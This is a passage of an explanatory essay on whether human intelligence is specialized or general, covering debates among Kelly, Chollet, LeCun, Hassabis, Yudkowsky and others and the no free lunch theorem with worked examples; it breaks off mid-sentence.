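# Is human intelligence specialized rather than general?

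## What would make an intelligence general or specialized?

Some writers and AI researchers claim that human intelligence is specialized: that people are good at the kinds of problem their ancestors had to solve in order to survive, and poor or helpless at most others. The technology writer Kevin Kelly has argued for a version of this, and so have the AI researchers François Chollet and Yann LeCun. Critics of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people in nearly every intellectual domain) use the claim in an argument whose simplest form has three lines:

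1. Human intelligence is specialized.
2. Human intelligence was the only example of general intelligence that anyone had.
3. So there is no general intelligence to build or to scale up.

People dispute both whether line 1 is true and whether line 3 follows. Much of the dispute over line 1 comes from the word "general", which can mean one thing in line 1 and another in line 3.

Two ideas in AI research seem to depend on general intelligence existing. One is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses the term for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter requires systems that outperform people, but only at most economically valuable work. *AI Must Embrace Specialization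 via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, by Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026), sorts the definitions by whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by whether the tasks that count are all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks humans can do, or only the important tasks humans can do.

The other idea is the intelligence explosion, a runaway rise in AI capability that would come from AI systems designing better AI systems. I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, proposed it in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a repeated process in which a first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. In *Artificial Intelligence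 as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out that a graph of intelligence rising over time assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale from less to more intelligent. They doubt that any such scale exists.

### Four meanings of "general"

The most demanding meaning of general intelligence is competence in every possible environment. Someone with this ability could play any video game a programmer might write, and play it well, including mazes in nine dimensions and games whose rules no person would bother to learn. Legg and Hutter (2007) gave this idea its standard form in *Universal Intelligence*. Drawing on psychologists' definitions, they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula makes that range as wide as possible. As Genewein and colleagues explain it, an agent's score is its average performance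 across all computable tasks (those a computer program could in principle run), with simpler tasks counting for more. The measure has no threshold at which an agent becomes intelligent. The maximum score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that real computers can only approximate.

People fall well short of that maximum. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note, for example, that nobody can sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their head. They add that no finite being could achieve every goal in every environment. By this definition, every finite mind is specialized, and the only open question is how specialized it is.

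Breadth of skill is a more modest notion, the range of tasks a system can already do. A building caretaker who can unblock a drain, rewire a lamp, keep the accounts and calm an angry tenant has far more breadth than a chess program that would beat him at chess every time. Breadth is therefore different from level of ability, though the two are easy to confuse in data, as Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) show with a constructed example in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. Two agents answer the same 24 questions, spread over six tasks, and both average 0.625. The first gets some marks on every task, and the second fails two tasks completely. Sorting the questions by difficulty makes the second agent look more general, even though the first scores on more tasks. The second consistently gets the easy questions right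 and does worse as they get harder, while the first is patchy at every level and misses every question of one particular kind. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call an agent fully general if it covers all tasks up to some level of difficulty, however low, so an assistant that could do every simple task and nothing harder would be general but not very capable.

Breadth of learning is the range of tasks a system can learn to do, given realistic time and data. A teenager who has never played the guitar or kept bees could learn to do either. Legg and Hutter illustrate how this differs from present skill by asking whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child can do much less and makes mistakes an adult would know to avoid, but learns and adapts quickly. The adult therefore ranks higher if we judge intelligence by present skill, but may not if we judge it by learning.

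The condition about realistic time and data matters because, as Legg and Hutter observe, a system with unlimited time could try vast numbers of solutions until one worked, which might take very little intelligence. A public disagreement in December 2025 was partly about this condition. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and held that the brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have finite time, memory and attention, and within those limits can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Their reply puts realistic limits on the learner but still measures its success against every possible problem, which is the standard for universal intelligence. Someone could accept their reply and still think that people can learn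 most of what they are likely to need in the actual world.

In people, skill is a fair sign of the ability to learn. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gives the example of chess. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and can probably learn many other things. The same inference does not hold for machines, because engineers can make a program very good at one task by building in knowledge of that task or by giving it unlimited practice, and the program may be unable to learn anything else. Chollet therefore proposes to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system turns its starting knowledge and experience into new skills, over a stated range of tasks.

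Psychologists also use "general" in a statistical sense. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so pupils with large vocabularies tend to be better than their classmates at number puzzles. The g factor is a statistic that summarizes this pattern of differences between people. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues stress that it describes the population sampled and does not measure how broad any one person's abilities are. Chollet compares it to physical fitness. He expects that if researchers tested people on sprinting, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws, all the scores would correlate and a general fitness factor would emerge. That factor would not show that the human body can function in every environment, since even the fittest person would soon die on the surface of Venus.

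### How the mind is built, and what it starts with

How a mind works on the inside is a separate question from how much it can do. It might consist of many modules, each for one kind of problem, or it might run mostly on one shared mechanism. Both views have a long history in psychology and AI, according to Chollet. Evolutionary psychologists have tended to see the mind as a collection of special-purpose programs, while Locke and many later thinkers saw it as a blank slate that experience fills in. Chollet thinks both views are probably wrong.

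An intelligence can be general even if its parts are specialized, and a single shared mechanism doesn't guarantee generality. A hospital treats a wide range of illnesses through departments that each treat only a few. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that some AI models work similarly, routing each query to a subset of their parameters that suits the task. Chollet describes a program with no dedicated parts and a single way of learning. It stores each situation it has met together with the right response, and in a new situation it uses the response stored for the nearest one. Given unlimited training data, such a program could master any video game, but it would still be nearly useless in any situation unlike those it has stored.

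What a learner starts with matters as much as its layout. A prior is an assumption that a learner has before it sees any data from a task. A child who watches a ball roll under a sofa and looks for it on the other side is relying on the prior that objects still exist when they are out of sight. Chollet divides human priors into three kinds. Some concern the body, such as the reflex by which a newborn grasps a finger. Some concern how to learn, such as the expectation that events have causes. The rest concern the outside world, and for these he draws on the theory of core knowledge, whose proponents hold that people start life with basic notions of objects, agents, number and space.

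The effect of a prior is easiest to see when the task changes and the prior no longer fits. When people are asked for the shortest route through a small scatter of points, they do almost as well as possible, apparently by eye. When they are asked for the longest route through the same points, the results Chollet cites show them doing worse than one of the simplest rules, which is to always go next to the farthest point. The two instructions are about equally simple, but finding short routes resembles something that human ancestors did constantly.

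People's innate assumptions could be taken as evidence that human intelligence is narrow. Chollet argues that these assumptions are also why people learn certain kinds of skill so efficiently, and that a learner without any would have no basis for learning. If he is right, the same assumptions that make the mind specialized relative to all possible problems also help it learn quickly to solve the ones it actually meets.

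### A person learning to drive

An eighteen-year-old at her first driving lesson can't yet drive, so driving is outside her breadth of skill, but it is well inside her breadth of learning. After some lessons and practice, she will cope with roads she has never seen and with events no instructor mentioned, such as a mattress in the fast lane. Chollet places this sort of competence in the middle of a scale. Lower down is an image classifier trained on many labeled photographs that can tell cats from dogs in new ones. Higher up is the ability to take on entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before. The student has some of that ability too, because driving is only one of many things she could have chosen to learn. Cars are also far too recent for evolution to have prepared her for them in particular. She therefore looks general by the standard of learning.

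An eighteen-year-old learning to drive already assumes that a truck still exists when it passes behind a building, and that the other drivers are trying to get somewhere. Some of these assumptions may be innate and others learned over eighteen years, but both count as priors for the task of driving. Systems without them can need enormous amounts of data. In 2019 Chollet cited a finding that 30 million training situations were not enough for a deep-learning model to learn to drive from labeled examples alone. That finding applies to one training method of its time and sets no limit on what machines can do, but it suggests how much less a human has to learn because of her priors.

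The task also suits her because engineers designed the windshield, the pedals and the road signs for someone with her eyes, limbs and reaction time. Now suppose the streets had four spatial dimensions. A computer could simulate such a city fairly easily, so it belongs among the computable environments. People navigate very well in two dimensions and considerably worse in three. According to Chollet, they effectively can't navigate in four at all. The student would probably fail her test in such a city however long she practiced. She is a specialist relative to the full range of possible environments, although her abilities are the same as in the previous paragraph and only the set of tasks has changed.

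### Which evidence bears on which meaning

Mathematical results are most directly relevant to universal intelligence. Under the best known, the no free lunch theorem, no learning or search method beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. Chollet, who uses the theorem himself, notes that this equally weighted set does not match the problems that arise in a universe with particular laws of physics. Using the theorem to argue that human learning is limited therefore also requires a premise about which problems the world contains.

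To measure breadth of skill, researchers need a large and varied set of tasks at several levels of difficulty, and the result depends a good deal on who picks them. Intelligence tests include only tasks that people can do, since any others would be pointless, so doing well across such a test can't show that people are general in some wider sense. Comparisons with machines also need care, because being worse at a task is different from being unable to do it. A calculator beats everyone at long division, but people can still do it, though slowly and badly.

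Testing how broadly a learner can learn requires tasks that are new to it, and information about what it already knew and how much it practiced. Relevant evidence includes experiments on whether practice at one task improves performance at another, and the historical record of people learning things like algebra and the piano, which played no part in human evolution. Evidence about how the mind is built comes from other sources, such as studies of infants, brain scans and the effects of brain injury. A patient who loses one ability and keeps the rest is evidence that the mind has separate parts, but such an injury doesn't show much about how much a healthy person can learn.

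The evidence for the common factor comes from many people's test scores, and it is hard to apply to other kinds of mind. Current language models score above the human average on IQ tests. In people, such scores may go along with a wider set of abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that this is at best a correlation within one species, and that a machine's high score does not justify assuming it has the other abilities.

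## Who says human intelligence is specialized, and what do they conclude from it?

The idea that the mind is a collection of special-purpose abilities is much older than the argument about superintelligence. Chollet traces it to Darwin and dates its modern form to the 1960s and 1970s, when many AI researchers thought of machines similarly. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, defined AI in 1968 as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. On this view, engineers could build an intelligent machine by writing down human skills one at a time, as rules and facts. John McCarthy, another founder, cared more about machines that could handle tasks nobody had prepared them for, but few researchers shared his priority.

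In those years the claim made people hopeful about AI, because engineers could build a mind made of separate skills one skill at a time. In 2017 Kelly and Chollet each used a version of the claim to argue that fears of a runaway superintelligence were misplaced. LeCun agrees with them about human intelligence but still expects machines to surpass people.

### A ladder or a space

People at Kelly's talks kept asking him whether AI would become so much smarter than humans that it would take their jobs and resources and make them extinct. In an April 2017 essay, Kelly answered that this scenario depends on five assumptions that have no evidence, and he countered each with a "heresy". The second heresy is that humans do not have general-purpose minds. His argument relies more on the first, that intelligence has many dimensions.

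Kelly objects to treating intelligence like loudness, as a single rising line with a small animal at the bottom and a genius further up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom draws it this way in his book *Superintelligence*. Kelly compares this to the old ladder of evolution, on which fish lead to reptiles and eventually to people. Every species alive today comes from an equally long line of survivors, so a cockroach is as evolved as a human. He thinks minds are no easier to rank. Nobody knows how to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, because there are many kinds of thinking, with many measures and no common one.

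Kelly therefore imagines a space of all possible minds, in which deduction, spatial reasoning, long-term memory and every other kind of thinking each have their own dimension. He sees the human mind as a very particular type that evolved to keep one species alive on one planet. In this space it would be "stuck in the corner somewhere", not in the middle with specialized minds around it. He says machines will occupy other places, and compares them to aircraft. Engineers took their inspiration from birds but ended up with propellers and fixed wings, a way of flying that no animal uses. He expects AI systems to think in similarly unfamiliar ways and to exceed people in many dimensions, and he would call such minds extra-human rather than superhuman.

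Kelly also says that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. If it were, nobody could say how likely AI was to become smarter than humans, yet Kelly puts the chance low but above zero. His argument needs only the weaker claim that when intelligence has many dimensions, two minds often can't be ranked, because each is better at something. But a girl whose marks are higher than her brother's in every subject is the better student, however much weight anyone gives to math or French. A machine that exceeded people on every dimension would be smarter than people in the same way. Kelly predicts that no such machine will come, just as no single machine today beats an average person at every physical task. His reason is the engineer's rule that a design can't be best at everything, which is a separate premise that doesn't follow from intelligence having many dimensions.

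Kelly's other heresies have little to do with specialization. He argues that truly human-like thought would need human-like tissue, and that it is cheaper to have a child. He doubts that intelligence can grow without limit, and asks why humans could not already be at the maximum. In 2017, he reported that none of the AI experts he consulted could show him that AI was improving exponentially. He also argues that thinking alone solves few problems. Even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's, he says, would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. That point would also apply to a perfectly general mind, so a reader could reject his claim that human intelligence is specialized and still accept much of his case.

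Kelly concludes that superhuman AI is a myth. He compares people who wait for it to the Pacific cargo cults, whose followers expected Second World War aircraft to return with more goods. But he admits that he could be wrong and that someone might discover a universal measure of intelligence. Like those who worry about superintelligence, he believes engineers should try to give AI values that match ours. He thinks the risk, like that of an asteroid strike, deserves some preparation but should not govern policy on everything else.

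### The problem of being human

Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, published "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in the same year. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which quotes much of the essay.

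Chollet wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He cited the no free lunch theorem and observed that every intelligent system we know of is specialized. A Go program is specialized in playing Go, an octopus in the problem of being an octopus, and a human in the problem of being human. He doubted that a newly made human brain, placed in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea, would learn to use eight limbs or survive more than a few days, because a human brain comes with built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a head that turns. He argued that upbringing matters too, since children who grow up in the wild without human culture never acquire language.

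Chollet used specialization to argue against an intelligence explosion, which would require an AI to improve its own "brain" again and again and to gain a great deal each time. If intelligence depends on a particular body, environment, upbringing and problem, he argued, then improving the brain alone will achieve little, just as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt doesn't increase its output. He noted that people with exceptionally high IQs don't have exceptional power over the world, and that most human problem-solving ability lies outside the skull, in books, tools and institutions. Science already improves the means of doing science, but in his judgment its progress has been roughly linear.

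Chollet thought civilization as a whole might well create superhuman AI over a long period. But he denied that one of these AIs could then design something greater than itself, any more than a single person can.

Yudkowsky replied that some problems are much broader than others, and that the problem humans solve is broad enough to get people to the Moon, where no octopus can go. He conceded that people are not absolutely general, and that they can function on the Moon because the regularities they learned on Earth still hold there. He also granted that the part of the human brain that controls movement may be too rigid to run an octopus body. But he thought someone at a console could probably learn to steer an octopus-shaped robot by deliberate practice, much as people learn to fly airplanes. He added that needing some experience in a new body or environment is different from needing a lot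 of it, and that taking three days to master an octopus body would hardly be a setback for an AI.

The Moon example shows a weakness in Chollet's phrase "the problem of being human." If that problem includes space travel, it seems to include anything people turn out to be able to do, so calling people specialists in it doesn't indicate how wide their range is. Chollet could answer that reaching the Moon took thousands of people and centuries of accumulated knowledge, which fits his view that human ability comes mostly from civilization rather than from individual brains. But this answer supports his claim about where the ability is located and doesn't settle how narrow it is.

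### General in a limited sense

Two years later, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet treated general intelligence as a matter of degree that always depends on a range of tasks, and no longer wrote that it does not exist. He said people have a great deal of it, but that their intelligence is general only "in a limited sense".

He also gave more credit to evolution. Natural selection favored adaptable creatures, so human abilities extend well past the situations that produced them. Bodies that evolved to run on the savanna can climb Everest and play basketball, and minds that evolved there can learn the piano and linear algebra. Chollet found this remarkable and thought anyone who wanted to build broad AI should study it. He still called human intelligence highly specialized, because most conceivable tasks are beyond it, including some that sound ordinary, such as planning more than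 a few years ahead or multiplying ten-digit numbers in one's head.

Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills also takes into account how hard it is to generalize from the experience a system has had. To make the definition precise, he separates the learner from what it produces. During training, the learner receives situations from a task, such as positions in a board game, and feedback on its responses. It then produces a "skill program", a frozen version of what it has learned, which must handle new situations without the learner's help. If engineers train a neural network to play a game, the training procedure is the learner and the finished network is the skill program. How well the network plays measures skill. Measuring intelligence also requires knowing how much prior knowledge and practice went into producing that level of play. On this definition, a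 learner that becomes competent at an unfamiliar game after twenty rounds is more intelligent than one that needs twenty million, provided they started with similar knowledge.

Chollet's definition also assigns each task a value, which sets whether the task counts and how much, and he calls the choice of values subjective. Someone measuring human-like intelligence would give no value to tasks that have no place in human life. The same learner could therefore score high over one range of tasks and low over another, and neither score would be its intelligence in an absolute sense.

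In this paper, Chollet concludes that because human intelligence is a broad ability fitted to human concerns, AI has no final solution, and researchers have to say which tasks they care about. If the human brain instead ran an algorithm for universal intelligence, AI would be a single problem, and copying the brain might be the quickest way to solve it. He proposes that researchers use people as their standard for now. Machines could go beyond that standard, he adds, since he sees no reason to assume that people are the most efficient learners possible or have the widest range.

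In his later statements, Chollet treats general intelligence as something real and desirable. In posts quoted in *LLMs won't lead to AGI*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he describes it as the ability to adapt to situations that neither evolution nor past experience has prepared you for. In a talk described in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he complained that the pursuit of ever larger models had blurred the line between memorized skills and true general intelligence. Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, called for tests of how well AI systems explore unfamiliar environments and acquire new skills efficiently, "as humans do". He was still pursuing this in March 2026, when the podcast Lightcone (2026) presented the third version of his ARC benchmark as a test of learning and reasoning in entirely new environments.

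In 2017 Chollet used humans as an example of a specialist, and by 2025 he used them as an example of the flexible learner that AI ought to match. His position changed less than these examples suggest. The first ARC, published with the 2019 paper, consisted of puzzles meant to require only core knowledge. A test like that measures how well a system handles new problems within the human range, and was not intended to show that the range covers everything. Chollet can therefore praise human adaptability and still hold that it has narrow limits. He has, however, dropped the flat statement that general intelligence does not exist, which was the easiest version of his argument for critics of superintelligence to use.

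### LeCun's complaint about a word

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has made this claim since at least 2019. In an interview that year on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said he disliked the term AGI because it implies that human intelligence is general, when it is really "very, very specialized".

LeCun illustrated this with a thought experiment. About a million nerve fibers run from each eye to the brain. If someone cut them and reconnected them in random order, the brain would still receive the same information, but he was certain that it would never learn to see as well, even if this happened in infancy. Neurons in the visual cortex connect mainly to their neighbors, so they rely on signals from nearby points in the world arriving at nearby places in the brain. He added that the visual cortex can implement only a tiny fraction of the possible ways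 to classify its input.

The example is a prediction based on anatomy, since LeCun cited no experiment. If it is right, it shows that the visual system has a strong prior about space, but it shows much less about intelligence as a whole, because a person with very poor sight can still learn law or music. Fridman made a related objection in the interview, saying he was impressed by how many different domains people can learn. LeCun answered that people seem general to themselves because they cannot imagine the tasks that are beyond them. He agreed that we are "general to all the things we can imagine", but said those are a very small part of what is possible. He compared the rest to heat. A physicist can describe a container of gas by its pressure, volume and temperature while knowing almost nothing about how each molecule moves. Those motions might have a strong pattern that people are not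 wired to perceive.

This explains how people could feel that their intelligence is general when it isn't. The limitation matters little if the problems people can't imagine are mostly patternless ones that no one will ever need to solve. But if some have useful structure, as LeCun suggests they might, then machines could find things that people have missed, and human limits become a reason to expect more from AI.

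At Columbia University in October 2024, LeCun said of AGI, "I hate that term", and repeated that humans are highly specialized. *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* (Currin, 2024) reports that he nonetheless believes machines can reach human-level intelligence. He preferred the name "advanced machine intelligence" (AMI), which Meta had adopted while he was its chief AI scientist. In Paris in February 2025, he described AMI as systems that learn how the world works from sensory input, can remember, plan and reason, and are safe by design, according to a transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. These goals are no less ambitious than what most people mean by AGI.

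### The dispute with Hassabis

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports LeCun's public disagreement with Demis Hassabis in December 2025. On the podcast *The Information Bottleneck*, LeCun said that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, and that this makes no sense because human generality is an illusion. As evidence, he mentioned how badly people play chess compared with computers. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", and Elon Musk then posted that Hassabis was right.

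Hassabis accepted part of LeCun's case, writing that any practical system is finite and so has to specialize to some degree in whatever it is learning. But besides arguing from what a brain could learn in principle, he pointed out that people invented chess, modern science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

LeCun replied in February 2026, in the paper on specialization that he wrote with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. They deny confusing general with universal intelligence, since in their view people have neither. They focus on what a brain could compute in principle and in practice, and don't address the inventions. The inventions are better evidence about breadth of learning, because real people produced them in a limited time with limited memories.

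Hassabis and LeCun disagree less than their language suggests. Both think that finite minds have to specialize somewhat and that people can learn a great deal. They could also both be right about the range of what people can do, since Hassabis finds it enormous compared with what foragers needed to do, while LeCun finds it tiny compared with all possible tasks. They disagree more about how AI will develop. On the same podcast, LeCun called predictions of AGI within a year or two delusional and said that language models would not achieve it. But someone who thought human intelligence perfectly general could agree with him about that, because it is a judgment about a technology.

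### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues organize their paper around five positions:

1. Human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way.
2. An intelligence can be extremely useful without being general.
3. Researchers and companies do not agree on what AGI means.
4. The existing definitions of it are inadequate.
5. The field should aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence instead.

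Under the first position, they reject two common reasons for calling people general. One is that an educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as planning a trip, threading a needle and thinking abstractly. The other is that people can specialize in any given task, from medicine to plumbing. They consider both reasons circular, because "any task" means any task that suits humans. This is a fair criticism of the claim that people are general in an absolute sense, but it has less force against the more modest claim that people can learn an unusually large number of useful things. The paper itself says that humans can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things", which is a meaningful kind of generality if the standard is breadth of learning.

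Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition of the field's goal to be achievable, consistent and open to measurement. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as unachievable with finite resources. They reject OpenAI's because testing it would require an ever-growing list of jobs. Chollet's, they argue, is inconsistent, since an intelligence that is general in a limited sense is a contradiction in terms. (Few people would say the same of a general store, which does not sell everything.)

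Their alternative, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), is a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They measure progress by how fast a system learns new tasks. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but they object to calling it general and don't want to judge machines against people. They see human-level scores as a distraction, because a program that improves by playing against itself can surpass human performance without imitating it.

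The two measures also treat prior knowledge differently. Chollet takes built-in knowledge into account so that engineers can't raise a system's score just by adding more of it. The SAI measure, speed of learning, rewards such knowledge. Suppose a company fills a system with facts about chemistry, and the system then learns a new laboratory procedure in five minutes. That speed counts in its favor under the SAI measure, but Chollet would ask how much of the procedure it had effectively been given in advance. A customer may not care about the distinction, but it matters to anyone who wants to predict how the system will do outside chemistry.

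Goldfeder and colleagues leave "useful" undefined, and say that economic value or social agreement might serve as the standard. The choice matters a good deal because usefulness is their only way of deciding which tasks beyond human ability an SAI has to learn. An SAI would be able to learn to fold proteins or laundry. Their slogan, that the AI that folds our proteins should not fold our laundry, makes the narrower point that it would do each job best by specializing. Engineers could combine several specialists when they needed more than one skill. A system that met their definition could learn to outperform people at everything people do, which is more than many definitions of AGI demand.

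### Why the conclusions differ

Kelly and LeCun say nearly the same thing about the human mind but disagree about what it implies for machines. Kelly wonders whether people might already be at the limit of intelligence. LeCun regards human limits as shortcomings that leave machines plenty of room to do better. Kelly and LeCun agree that a system that tries to do everything will lose to specialists, but Goldfeder and colleagues propose to get around this by combining specialists. If that works, a group of machines could exceed people at every task even though no single machine did, and it would make little difference to a worker whether one machine or many had replaced her. Kelly accepts that machines as a class already beat people at physical tasks.

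Chollet's 2017 conclusion against an intelligence explosion depends less on specialization than his essay suggests. An explosion might fail to happen even if human intelligence were completely general, because experiments, hardware and institutions could still hold back each new system. It might also happen if every intelligence were specialized. Yudkowsky, in the MIRI reply, notes that natural selection did not shape people to build AI, and suggests that an AI might be specialized in programming in a way that human brains are not. A system that could only design better AI systems would be very narrow, but it would have the ability that an intelligence explosion requires.

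## Can mathematics show that no mind is general?

In his 2017 essay, quoted in the MIRI reply, Chollet wrote that we know "for a fact" from the no free lunch theorem that intelligence is never general. If the theorem proved this, we would have little reason to study children or intelligence tests to find out how general people are. LeCun makes a different mathematical argument, based on counting the tasks a brain could do. Hassabis and the physicist David Deutsch use the theory of computation to reach nearly the opposite conclusion.

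### Three switches and a lamp

David Wolpert published the theorem for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published a version for search in 1997. In the learning version, a learner sees examples with the right answers and then has to answer for examples it hasn't seen. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) give Wolpert's result for yes-or-no questions in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. Averaged over all possible problems with equal weight, every learner gets exactly 50% of the unseen examples right, the same as tossing a coin.

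The smallest interesting case is easy to check by hand. Suppose three switches on a wall control one lamp, and a visitor wants to work out how. Each switch can be up or down, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 positions. A wiring sets the lamp on or off in each position, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible wirings. The visitor tries five positions and finds that the lamp is on whenever the first switch is up and off whenever it is down. The three untried positions have only the second and third switches up, only the first and second up, and all three up. If only the first switch matters, the lamp will be off in the first of these positions and on in the other two.

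But eight of the 256 wirings fit everything she has seen, one for each way of filling in the missing answers. The table compares her predictions with those of a contrarian who always expects the opposite.

| Actual answers in the three untried positions | Visitor's correct predictions (off, on, on) | Contrarian's correct predictions (on, off, off) |
|---|---|---|
| off, off, off | 1 | 2 |
| off, off, on | 2 | 1 |
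| off, on, off | 2 | 1 |
| off, on, on | 3 | 0 |
| on, off, off | 0 | 3 |
| on, off, on | 1 | 2 |
| on, on, off | 1 | 2 |
| on, on, on | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 12 out of 24 | 12 out of 24 |

Any other set of predictions would also total 12, because in each untried position the lamp is on in four of the wirings and off in the other four. As long as all wirings are equally likely, trying more positions would not help a visitor predict the rest. After she had tried seven, two equally likely wirings would remain, one with the lamp on in the eighth position and one with it off.

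Wolpert and Macready's version concerns search, such as looking for the cheapest design or the fastest route. If a burglar faces four drawers, each of which may or may not contain a coin, there are 16 possible arrangements. Whichever drawer he opens first has a coin in 8 of them. If it is empty, whichever drawer he opens second has a coin in 4 of the remaining 8, and so on. Across all 16 arrangements, he does equally well on average whether he starts at the top, starts at the bottom or follows a hunch, provided he never opens the same drawer twice. In real houses, people keep money in some places more often than others, so an experienced burglar can do better by searching those places first.

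A textbook version by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, which Goldblum and colleagues also describe, doesn't average over tasks. For every learner, there is some task that it will probably do badly but another learner does perfectly. This rules out a learner that is best at everything. It doesn't show how often the bad tasks come up, or whether anyone will ever need to do them.

### When simple wirings are more common

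Now suppose electricians like simple wirings. In half of all houses, the electrician picks one of eight simple rules: the lamp is always on, is always off, follows one of the three switches, or does the opposite of one of them. In the other half, he picks one of the 256 wirings at random.

The visitor has seen the lamp follow the first switch five times. In one house in 16, the electrician chose that rule deliberately (a half times an eighth). In one house in 64, he chose at random and got one of the eight wirings that fit what she saw (a half times 8/256). The odds are therefore four to one that he chose the rule deliberately. If he did, all three of her predictions are right, and if he didn't, half of them are right on average. Her expected score is 90%, and the contrarian's is 10%.

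Her preference for simple rules doesn't lower her score in houses with random wirings, where everyone gets 50%. She would do worse than chance only if the electrician worked against her by making the lamp follow the first switch in exactly the positions she was likely to try and then breaking the pattern.

The theorem therefore counts against general intelligence only if the world is like the houses with random wirings. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called the theorem trivial and said that citing it to claim anything useful about the limits of AI is "not a promising sign".

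Chollet is still right that no learner can succeed without some assumption about the world. The visitor can't prove from her five observations that electricians like simple rules. Goldblum and colleagues trace this difficulty to David Hume, who asked in 1748 how anyone could justify expecting past patterns to continue without relying on that same expectation. But some assumptions leave much more open than others. Someone who assumes that the first switch controls every lamp will be helpless in the next house, while someone who assumes only that wiring tends to be simple can learn the switches in most houses. Both are specialists by the theorem's standard, but only the first is a specialist in the ordinary sense.

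### More and less general predictors

Yudkowsky makes a similar point in the MIRI reply with a coin that may not be fair. Laplace's rule of succession is a formula for predicting the next flip. It starts from the assumption that the coin has some fixed chance of landing heads and that every value of that chance is equally likely. After M heads and N tails, the probability that the next flip is heads is

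(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

With no flips, this gives one half. After four heads and no tails it gives 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about two thirds. A predictor that instead treats every sequence of flips as equally likely, as the no free lunch theorem does, can never learn anything from them. After a thousand heads in a row, it still puts the chance of another head at 50%, because it assumes that a thousand heads followed by a tail is as likely as a thousand and one heads.

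Yudkowsky uses the formula to arrange some predictors from less to more general:

1. A predictor that always gives heads a 73% chance is perfect for a coin with that bias, and useless for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time.
2. Laplace's rule needs a couple of hundred flips to settle near 73%, but it can learn 7% or any other value equally well.
3. A person can also spot patterns in the order of the flips. If the coin keeps landing heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule ends up giving heads a one in three chance every time, while a person soon predicts each flip with near certainty.
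4. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that no real computer can run, considers every pattern that a program could generate and gives shorter programs more weight. It would eventually learn any pattern whose program is much shorter than the data available.

The later predictors on this list do well in more of the kinds of environment that the real world tends to produce. They also lose little if the coin is fair, since Laplace's rule, for example, soon gets close to 50% and stays there. Yudkowsky argues that it would be perverse to deny this ordering just because all four predictors perform equally well when averaged over every possible sequence.

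The ordering is informal, as Yudkowsky says, and is clearest when one predictor can learn nearly everything another can, and more. A person with a pencil can apply Laplace's rule, so the person is more general than the rule. Animals are harder to compare, because an octopus can do things with eight arms that no person can. Yudkowsky's case that people are more general than octopuses therefore rests on what people have done, such as walking on the Moon. The coin flips show only that the comparison makes sense.

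### How simple is the actual world?

The visitor's success depended on electricians who like simple rules. Whether anything similar holds outside the example is a factual question, and Goldblum and colleagues investigated it using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A trillion zeros have very low complexity, since a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long run of fair coin flips almost always has high complexity, because no program for it is much shorter than the list of flips. Simple data are extremely rare among all possible data. At most about one string of bits in 500 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string.

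Goldblum and colleagues used this to prove their own version of the no free lunch theorem. If someone labels a large enough set of examples at random, there is almost never a pattern to learn, so with very high probability no model of limited size will do appreciably better than guessing.

Goldblum and colleagues then checked whether real datasets look like this by using trained neural networks to compress the labels. Recording a correct label takes a small fraction of a bit if the network gave it a high probability, but many bits if the network was confidently wrong. They added the size of the compressed network to the total, so a network that had memorized the labels would have saved no space. On most of the datasets they tried, including two standard collections of photographs, the total was far smaller than a plain list of labels, which would have been almost impossible if the labels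 had been random.

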